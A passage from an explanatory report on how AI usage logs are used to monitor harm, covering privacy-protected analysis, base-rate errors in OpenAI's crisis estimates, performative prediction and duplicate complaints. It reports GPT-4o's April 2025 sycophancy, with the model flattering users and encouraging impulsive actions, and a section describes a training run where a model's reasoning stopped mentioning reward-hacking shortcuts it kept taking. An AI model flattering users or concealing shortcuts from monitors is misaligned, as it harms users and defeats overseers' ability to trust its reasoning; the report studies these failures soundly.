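D and D′ are sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, M is the analysis, E is any set of possible results, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, plus δ. To meet this limit, Calliope has a model list keywords for each conversation, adds random noise to the keyword counts, and drops keywords whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. A language model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords. A smaller ε gives more privacy but leaves fewer keywords, so the topics are broader. If no keywords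 are left, the model has to suggest topics from its general knowledge.

These protections make it harder to detect a new harm early. Suppose a company samples 250,000 of its 100 million weekly conversations, or 1 in 400, and discards groups of fewer than 50. Victims of a new scam would need to have about 20,000 conversations about it in a week before it was likely to appear as its own group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even if the consequences are serious.

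### Questions about government services

The method works better for common topics. Iscenko and colleagues found that government services and civic obligations were over-represented almost twentyfold in Gemini conversations, relative to the time people spend on them. Nearly half of medical, legal, financial and government consultations took place outside nine-to-five business hours. Armstrong (2026), in *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, reports that 40.1% of the government and civic requests concerned licences, fines, fees and taxes, and 15.4% concerned social services such as disability benefits.

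Government paperwork's share of Gemini conversations is twenty times its share of people's time, which suggests that people find it unusually hard for the time it takes. These requests may still be a small part of Gemini's use. If people spend 0.1% of their time on government paperwork, the requests need to make up only 2% of conversations to give that ratio.

If such data showed that questions about one benefit form had suddenly doubled, an agency could check the form before complaints arrived. A rise in questions about how to appeal a refusal might also give it a few weeks' warning of a surge in AI-written appeals. But a deadline or an influx of new Gemini users could cause the same rise, and the data do not show whether anyone got the benefit they asked about. Google could notice a rise within days, but it published its April data on 23 July, so an agency that relied on published reports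 would learn of the rise months later.

### Estimates of mental health emergencies

The best-known attempt to measure harm from usage logs is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates how many people showed signs of three kinds of serious distress or dependence in a given week:

| | What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
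|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a related mental health emergency | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide | Explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

City AM's *ChatGPT* gives a figure of 560,000, which implies 800 million weekly users, and the other two counts of people are based on the same total. The three counts can't be added together because some users belong to more than one category. The two suicide figures also measure slightly different things, since only the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

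The number of people can grow even if the rate does not. OpenAI now has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.07% of them would be 840,000 people.

OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change significantly as its definitions, methods and users change. It also explains that a classifier that detects a useful share of the real cases will also produce some false positives. For rare events, those false positives can easily outnumber the real cases.

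Suppose that 700 of a million users (0.07%) really are having an emergency and that a classifier detects 90% of them, or 630. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 999,300:

| False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Apparent share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 86% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 0.16% |
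| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 1.06% |

Most of a classifier's flags would be wrong even if it wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand. The number of flags would also be a poor measure of the trend in real emergencies. If emergencies doubled, flags would rise by only 39%. If emergencies stayed constant but the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, perhaps because a new slang phrase became popular, flags would rise by 61%.

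OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates or say whether it had corrected them for false positives. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users that its system flagged, very different true rates could have produced it. The true rate could be 0.02% if the system caught every case and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, or 0.1% if it caught 70% of cases and wrongly flagged no one. Among 800 million users, those rates would mean 160,000 and 800,000 people.

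Human reviewers could help measure these errors, though they would not always agree. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. It may be just as hard to judge from text alone whether a user is in danger.

Even a perfect classifier would give unstable results for rare events in a small sample. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week and estimates that about 0.002% of conversations broke the company's election rules. In a sample of that size, 0.002% is five conversations. If the next week's sample contained ten, Anthropic could not tell a real doubling from chance.

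The groups that tools like Clio produce are even less suitable for counting harms. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one. Claude also tends to describe minor faults in strong terms, such as calling legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will produce different groups, so a group can grow or shrink even when the conversations haven't changed. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the groups only to understand what each category contains. It adds that the original accuracy tests covered the topics of conversations, not judgments about how users feel or how Claude behaves.

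### User feedback and the over-agreeable GPT-4o

ChatGPT users can also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, this feedback contributed to a faulty update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

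OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been keeping the flattery in check. The company did not publish an experiment that tested the changes separately.

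The model passed OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured excessive agreement. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user data were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

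A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the ratings were biased as well as imprecise. Someone who gets a recipe with the wrong oven temperature finds out and may give the response a thumbs-down, but someone whose chatbot praises their plan to stop taking their medication may give that response a thumbs-up. Users report almost none of this kind of harm, and some of the harmful events are recorded as positive feedback.

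OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore discovered the problem partly through user data, which had also helped cause it.

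After GPT‑4o became too agreeable, OpenAI said it would test for excessive agreement and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user data looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but people who enjoy constant agreement may stay satisfied for a long time.

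### Activity that the logs miss or distort

Agents create a lot of traffic without a person typing each message. According to TechInformed, Anthropic classed 75% of records from customers who connect their own software to Claude as automation in its November 2025 data, compared with 45% of conversations on its consumer site. Automation here means handing over a task, so not all of it involves agents. Published studies usually leave this traffic out. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their study of Claude use, and Iscenko and colleagues could not analyse the content of requests from Google's paying software customers. An agent that filed thousands of complaints through a business customer's software would not appear in either study.

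Automated traffic also gets into consumer data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that send requests on an industrial scale to copy a model's abilities. These requests don't come from ordinary users.

Traffic from AI agents can make a harm look rarer than it is. Suppose people send 100 million messages a day and 50,000 of them, or 0.05%, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If agents add another 100 million messages about spreadsheets and software, the share falls to 0.025%, although just as many people are in danger. Counting users instead of messages avoids this error, unless the agents run on large numbers of fake accounts.

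The companies' figures are difficult to combine because many people use more than one company's assistant. A woman who asks ChatGPT about a stalker on Monday and Gemini on Tuesday would count as two users, and neither company would know about the other conversation. Someone planning a crime could divide their questions between assistants so that no single log looks suspicious. The companies also use different categories, which TechInformed notes is one reason Anthropic's and Google's figures on automation are not directly comparable.

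Developers of open-weight models normally receive no record of conversations, because anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own hardware. If a company got better at banning fraudsters and they moved to an open-weight model, the company's logs would show less fraud while victims lost as much as before. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much harmful use has moved to open-weight models.

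Business conversations may also become harder for AI companies to analyse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a system that stores business data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. The system still checks for misuse, and more than 100 organisations in fields such as health care and finance helped to develop it. But if Anthropic doesn't store these conversations itself, its researchers probably can't include them in a study of how people use Claude.

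Companies also change their classifiers. OpenAI said in a post about users in crisis that its system had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. It later described work on detecting danger that becomes clear only over several messages. Such improvements should help users, but they also make it harder to compare figures from before and after the change. In the example of a million users, a classifier that improved from detecting 60% of emergencies to 90% would flag 630 real cases instead of 420. Anyone who did not know about the change would see the 50% increase as a worsening crisis. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its future figures might not be comparable with those it had just published.

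### Privacy and outside research

Companies have good reasons to limit access to their logs. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, often in enough detail for someone who knows them to recognise them. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from simulated medical conversations in their own copy of Clio. Anthropic considers an attack through planted conversations possible, but too difficult in practice to be worth the effort. Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, according to Tamkin and colleagues, because usage data could reveal information about their customers to competitors.

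The privacy argument is weaker because some chatbot sites share conversation data with other companies. Bekos and colleagues examined 42 sites, including some for health and legal advice, and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact words.

Researchers want more access because they can't check what the companies publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the computer scientist Anka Reuel says in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. A company can choose which questions to study and which results to release, and outsiders would not know what it had left out.

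Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a compromise the company piloted that year. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received summaries and totals but never saw a conversation. Anthropic could not veto findings it disliked, but it removed or edited less than 5% of the groups in each study, mainly to hide how users had got round its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not. Annamalai and colleagues object that this test did not cover an attacker who plants conversations.

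The pilot also showed how hard it is to do good research without reading the data. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that are more often casual or creative than conversations with Claude. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had confused the model. A team that could read even a few hundred conversations would find such mistakes much more easily.

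Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies. This will protect users better but make new and rare harms harder to find.

Outsiders can collect their own data. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, describes a working paper that compared surveys of how workers use AI with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlation was as low as 0.10, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The logs showed no AI use for one type of work that, according to Voss, covers 43% of workers. Either source could be wrong, since workers may misremember what they did and a model may misclassify their conversations.

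For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share a year of their ChatGPT conversations. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. The volunteers may differ from other users, but the project provides an independent check on what the companies report about common topics.

It would be much less useful for checking OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania. The published figures cover 65,689 adults, so if all of them used ChatGPT every week and were typical of other users, 0.07% would be about 46 people a week. People in a crisis may also be less willing to share their conversations. A proper check would need a sample from OpenAI's own logs, which outsiders could get only with the company's cooperation or through rules that give researchers access.

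## Performativity: when monitoring changes the data it uses

After OpenAI included users' thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's training, the model became too agreeable, and a thumbs-up became weaker evidence of a good answer. This is an example of performativity, in which using a prediction or measurement changes what it describes. Similarly, if a regulator prioritises complaints that mention identity theft, people will learn to mention it.

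### External and internal causes

Much of the distortion that AI assistants cause is not performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates external shifts, which are unrelated to the model, from internal shifts, which result from its use. For a flu estimate based on searches, the move to chatbots is external, because people would ask ChatGPT about their coughs even if no health agency counted searches. But when people copy a complaint letter because companies gave relief to others who sent it, the shift is internal to the complaint system.

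A useful test for performativity is whether the data would have changed if nobody had acted on the signal. The answer depends on the system. Google's extra search suggestions changed what people typed, so they were performative. But its flu estimates were not why Google added them, so for the flu model they were an external change.

The cause of drift matters because it affects how retraining works. A model retrained on recent data can follow external drift, which continues at its own pace. But if people are responding to the model, each new version can set off another change.

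Fybish and Susnjak also distinguish two effects on the data. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but each feature means what it did before. For example, a rule that helps victims of identity theft may lead more real victims to complain. In a concept shift, the feature itself changes meaning. If people who are not victims also start to write "identity theft", the phrase becomes weaker evidence of a theft, and an analyst needs new ground truth to measure by how much.

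### Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas

Social scientists described these problems in the 1970s. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more an indicator influences decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. For example, a bank that regulators judge by its number of complaints might hide its complaint form, which makes the count less accurate and the treatment of customers worse.

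Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic models in 1976. Relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under past policies, so they may not hold under a new one. A regulator that has always ignored disputes under $50, for instance, can't use its old records to predict how many it would receive after promising to investigate them.

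Performativity is broader than Goodhart's law because nobody has to manipulate anything. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route after a concert. So many drivers follow the recommendation that the route becomes congested, which makes the prediction wrong even though each driver only wanted to get home.

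The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because forecasts change the outcomes they predict. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him by showing that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, describes their answer.

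Suppose a higher flu forecast persuades more people to get vaccinated, so that the share who catch flu is 12% minus half the forecast. If the forecast were 12%, only 6% would catch flu, but a forecast of 8% would be correct. If the response changes abruptly at a certain forecast level, there may be no correct forecast. For example, suppose fraudsters send 100 false complaints a week, but stop if the regulator forecasts at least 50, because it then checks every complaint. There would be no false complaints after a forecast of 50 or more, and 100 after any lower forecast.

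### Models that produce their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. In the paper, θ stands for a model's settings, such as the score above which a regulator investigates a complaint, and D(θ) stands for the data that result from using that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data would be the same whichever model was in use, whereas here changing θ changes the data.

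A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on one record, z. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself produces:

**PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)**

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

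Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. The same arithmetic applies to a lender with two equally large groups of customers. If the lender predicted a 50% risk for everyone, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. Customers with a high predicted risk pay more interest, which causes some of them to default. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2.

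| Model | Predicted default rates | Actual default rates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model is exactly right about both groups. The optimal model is wrong about both but has a smaller average error, because it pushes the groups further apart and so makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Here steering causes extra defaults in the riskier group, so a low performative risk does not mean that a model is good for the people it describes.

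### When retraining settles

Organisations usually deal with shifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues analyse the simplest version, in which the organisation repeatedly collects the data that its current model produces and fits the best new model to them. Whether this settles down depends on three numbers:

- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by 1 unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε.
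- **γ (strong convexity)** is a minimum for how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change by 1 unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining can fail to converge. A large γ helps because it keeps each new model close to the best fit, while a large β lets a small change in the data move the model a long way.

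Suppose software scores complaints for severity and a regulator investigates those above a threshold, θ. The average score would be 10 if people ignored the threshold, but they write more dramatic complaints as it rises, so the average is 10 + εθ. Each round, the regulator resets the threshold to the latest average. Choosing the average is the same as minimising squared error, a loss for which γ/β is 1.

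| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold if ε = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| Threshold if ε = 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 99.3 |

With ε at 0.5, the threshold approaches 20, the value at which it would stop changing (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20). With ε at 1.2, each increase leads to a larger one and the threshold grows without limit. Real scores usually have a maximum, so complaints would instead cluster near the top of the scale, where their scores would be too similar to distinguish them.

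Harm has not changed in either row. Even in the stable case, the average severity score has doubled, so anyone who read it as a measure of harm would wrongly conclude that harm had risen. The regulator could not detect this error from its data, because the threshold fits them perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Convergence only means that the model has stopped changing, so an overseer still needs ground truth to find out what the scores mean.

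### How assistants could strengthen the response

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records. A lender repeatedly retrained a model that predicted default, and applicants could change three of the ten features it used, such as their number of open credit lines. These changes did not affect whether they would default. Each applicant weighed the benefit of a better score against the burden of changing the features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but did not settle when ε was large.

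In this simulation, halving the cost of changing a feature doubles ε. An assistant makes it much easier to reword a complaint, so if complainants behave like the simulated applicants, assistants should raise ε.

Assistants could also raise ε by increasing the number of people who respond. Suppose that some complainants use an assistant that knows the regulator's threshold and adds that many points to their score, while the rest write as they always did. ε is then simply the share of people who use the assistant:

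| Share using the assistant | Stable threshold | Average score with the assistant | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 80% | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 100% | None | – | – |

The threshold rises faster as the share approaches 100%. People without the assistant suffer most, because their complaints are as serious as everyone else's but mostly fall below the threshold. If everyone used the assistant, the threshold would rise by 10 every round and never settle.

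An external shift can therefore make an internal one worse. People may adopt assistants for reasons unrelated to the regulator, such as help with homework, and then have them available when they need to complain. Perdomo and colleagues' basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it does not cover this case. In the example, a regulator that had settled on a threshold of 20 would see scores climb again as more people adopted assistants, and it could mistake the climb for growing harm.

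AI assistants could also spread successful tactics faster. People used to learn what worked from friends, credit repair businesses or social media. An assistant that searches the web could find a successful letter on the day someone posts it and adapt it for thousands of users. The CFPB's public database paired complaint texts with companies' responses, so anyone who wanted to train software to write successful complaints had millions of examples.

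The evidence for this is indirect. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to pay complainants whose complaints ChatGPT had edited, so complainants can gain from better wording. On Freelancer.com, employers stopped rewarding tailored proposals once AI could write them, much as a retrained model would. But neither finding shows that AI-assisted text responds to the rules of a particular monitor. If an assistant polishes every complaint the same way, whatever the regulator rewards, it causes a single external shift in the data, and ε, the data's sensitivity to the monitoring model, could stay low.

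A regulator could test this directly by changing the rule and measuring the response. For example, it could start prioritising complaints with exact dates in a randomly chosen half of its product categories. If assistants raise ε, exact dates should become more common in that half, and the increase should be largest among people who use assistants. The regulator would also have to check whether the dates were accurate. If they were, the performativity would be useful.

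### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A monitor can also distort its own data by helping people prevent harm. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) studies models that raise an alarm so that someone can prevent a bad outcome. In the paper's simulation, a model learns which cases are risky, and people act on its warnings and prevent the harm. A second model, trained on the resulting data, underestimates the risk, so people stop acting and the harm returns.

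Suppose a regulator's model identifies 100 lenders that each have a 60% chance of serious overcharging this year and 900 others that each have a 5% chance. Inspectors visit the 100 and reduce their risk to 3%. The year's data then contain 3 cases among the 100 and 45 among the 900. A model retrained on these figures would rate the 100 most dangerous lenders as safer than the rest. If the inspectors relied on those ratings and went elsewhere, about 57 more of the 100 would seriously overcharge.

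The error arises because the first model predicted what would happen without an inspection, and the second learned what happens with one. Boeken and colleagues call this difference performative bias, and it occurs here without any gaming by lenders or the involvement of an AI assistant. They show that an overseer can't recover the original risk from the data alone and needs a randomised experiment or further variables recorded both with and without the warnings.

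Predictions can also cause what they predict, which is harder to notice. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. If it predicts almost certain death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then appears correct in the hospital's records, even if the patient would have survived with treatment.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain why the effect of a prediction is hard to measure. A model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. If patients with certain symptoms always receive a bad prognosis and usually die, we can't tell from the data whether they die of the illness or because of the prognosis. Randomly varying the predictions would separate the two effects, because patients with the same symptoms would receive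 different prognoses. That would be unethical in this case, although a regulator could more easily justify randomly varying which low-priority complaints it reads first. With or without random variation, the organisation has to record its predictions to measure their effect, but many datasets contain only the features and the outcomes.

### Measuring the power to change behaviour

A small blog that ranks websites has almost no effect on what people read, but Google has a large one. Performative power is a measure of this difference. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause by changing its algorithm:

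**performative power = maximum over *a* of the average over *q* of E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|**

Here *q* is a person or a search, z₀(*q*) is what happens under the current algorithm, and zₐ(*q*) is what would happen under an alternative algorithm, *a*. An experiment can't try every alternative, so it can only give a lower bound on a company's power.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran such an experiment on search engines. They wanted to inform cases like the one in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid the ads and shopping boxes, or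 combined these changes. It recorded the position of the link the user clicked but not the search itself.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks. The researchers removed unreliable data and the data from each person's first four days, which left 45,625 clicks. Nearly 99% of the clicks were on Google.

| Change on Google | Effect on clicks on the affected result |
|---|---|
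| First result moved down one place | From 43% to 24% of clicks, a loss of 44% |
| First result moved down two places | A loss of 27 percentage points |
| Second result moved down one place | A loss of 39% |
| First result moved down one place, with ads and shopping boxes added | A loss of 66% |

The last row covers only searches for which Google normally showed a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted directly, so they may not be typical. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a shift of two places, and because assignment was random, position very likely caused the difference within the group.

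Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Google could therefore have reordered the results and concluded from the clicks that the new order was right. Google's own order still seemed better than the alternatives, since its usual first result received more clicks in first place than other results did when they were put there.

Google's changes to its search results can seriously distort harm monitoring that relies on website visits. Suppose a consumer agency counts clicks from Google to its page on reporting scams. If Google moved the page from first to second place, those clicks could fall by about 44% even if the number of scams stayed the same. Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that Google can also change the average number of clicks on ordinary results by at least 0.23 per search by adding or removing AI Overviews.

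AI assistants may have more of this power than search engines, because they often give one answer instead of ten links. The European Ombudsman already suspects that AI tools are sending it complainants. To measure the effect, an AI company could take users who describe a problem with a bank and randomly vary whether the assistant mentions the regulator. If 5% of users complained without the mention and 8% with it, the company's performative power over complaints would be at least 0.03. Among a million such users, adding or removing the mention would then change the number of complaints by 30,000, and the regulator might not know why.

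### Newer theory and its critics

The condition that ε must be less than γ/β is restrictive, and a regulator would rarely know the three numbers. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this condition for no-regret algorithms, a broad class of learning methods whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. It proves that if an organisation runs one of these methods and then picks at random from all the models it has used, the mixture is approximately stable, however strongly people respond to the models.

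This requires many rounds, each using a different model on real people. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce the number of rounds. Even so, the result suits a website that can update its recommendations every hour much better than a regulator that changes its rules once a year.

Optimal models are even harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an organisation can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on its own data. To be sure that a model is optimal, the organisation would have to know how people would respond to every alternative. For a complaints system, this could mean testing rules that are likely to fail people who need help.

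Stability may also be the wrong goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape the data while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and asks whether such a model is valuable. The model that predicted patients' deaths could pass a similar test comparing its predictions with outcomes.

According to Fybish and Susnjak, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi criticises two common attitudes to performativity. People who take the "appraisal" view welcome performative effects that lead to good outcomes. Khosrowi objects that this lets values shape a model in ways that can damage its credibility. For example, a health agency that exaggerated its flu forecast to encourage vaccination might save lives this winter, but people might not believe its forecast the next winter. People who take the "mitigation" view try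 to predict responses to a model and cancel them out, which can throw away real benefits. If complainants start to include accurate dates and amounts because they learn that regulators act on them, regulators have no reason to undo that effect.

### Training that hid the evidence

AI companies have the same problem when they train models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, the reasoning might include "I'll just hard-code the expected answer."

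Google measured how this signal can weaken when training also puts pressure on what the model writes in its reasoning. It analysed an existing training run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
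| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have been misled into thinking that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Words about shortcuts fell much more sharply, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the ones it still mentioned.

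Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the reasoning from the training process. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the other model to stop mentioning them. But this was only one small run, and the increase in shortcuts could have had another cause.

A developer can protect this signal by leaving the written reasoning out of the training score, which removes the pressure on the model to change it. A regulator can't treat complaints the same way, because people file them to get a problem fixed. But it can collect some of its evidence separately, for example through an anonymous survey whose answers have no effect on anyone's case.

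## Correcting distorted data with audits and statistics

Suppose a regulator receives a million reports in a year. Some are spurious, an unknown share are AI-assisted, and many victims report nothing. The regulator wants to know how many reports are genuine and how many events happened in total. Statisticians have corrections for both problems, most of which predate chatbots. Each correction works only if some factor stays constant or is independent of others, and AI assistants can make that condition false.

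### Grouping near-identical reports

The easiest correction is to count all copies of a text as one. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on public comments about proposed US regulations, counts a campaign of 50,000 near-identical comments as one cluster so that a single campaign can't dominate the statistics.

Software can find near-identical texts by breaking each one into short overlapping runs of words, called shingles. The similarity of two texts is then:

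**Jaccard similarity = shingles in both texts ÷ shingles in either text**

Checking every pair among a million reports would take about 500 billion comparisons. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes a method called MinHash that avoids this by turning each shingle into a number and keeping only the smallest numbers as the text's signature. Texts that share many shingles tend to have similar signatures, so the software has to compare only the likely matches in full.

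The table compares two complaints with a third, "The bank charged me twice in March", using three-word shingles.

| Complaint | Shingles in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank charged me twice in April" | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| "My bank took the payment two times in March" | 0 of 12 | 0 |

The complaint about April describes a different event but looks like a copy. The other complaint may describe the same event, but the software finds no connection.

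Grouping complaints that share a template can change the total considerably. According to McKenna's analysis in his Frank on Fraud blog post, *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, people filed 204 templates at least 1,000 times each. Those templates account for 886,847 of the 3.8 million published narratives, so counting each template once would cut the total by 23%.

That correction would be right only if all the reports sharing a template described a single real event. A thousand victims of the same data breach might copy one sample letter, and all their reports would be true. Drug-safety agencies avoid this error by comparing the details of each case. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* describes two such systems, which can match reports even if some details differ. They also require enough matching information before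 treating even identical reports as duplicates, because two reports containing only "woman, headache" could easily concern different women.

Matching on details also has problems, because reports of the same case often differ. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* found limited agreement on key fields among duplicates in the US Food and Drug Administration's database. It still concludes that, when looking for signs of a dangerous drug, removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than removing none.

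A regulator can also investigate a random sample from each large group of copies instead of deleting the whole group. If 30 of 100 sampled letters from a group of 5,000 prove genuine, the group contains about 1,500 genuine reports, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,050 to 1,950.

AI assistants make groups of related texts harder to find. In 2017, people sent the US Federal Communications Commission millions of comments about net neutrality, most of them made by swapping a few words in the same text. Researchers could spot these fairly easily, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020). A language model can rewrite the whole text for each sender. *DecomposeRL* (2026) notes that MinHash misses such paraphrases in the project's own data, so the project also compared embeddings.

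Comparing meanings catches more copies, but it also merges more independent victims whose chatbots happened to write similar letters.

Similarity between reports also can't show who sent them. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, a recommendation from ACUS, which advises US agencies on procedure, treats the three kinds of comment in its title as separate problems. A real supporter can submit a mass comment or one that software wrote, so an agency can find falsely attributed comments only by checking whether the named person submitted them.

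Outsiders can't group new CFPB complaints because the bureau has stopped publishing the complaint narratives. The law requires the bureau to maintain the database, but publishing the narratives was optional, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026).

### Correcting for known error rates

After grouping copies, the regulator might use a classifier to label each report genuine or spurious. Suppose it labels 60% of the million reports genuine. To find out how often it is wrong, the regulator takes an audit sample, a random subset of reports that staff investigate closely enough to supply ground truth. The results for 1,000 reports are:

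| | Classifier says genuine | Classifier says spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really genuine | 430 | 20 | 450 |
| Really spurious | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

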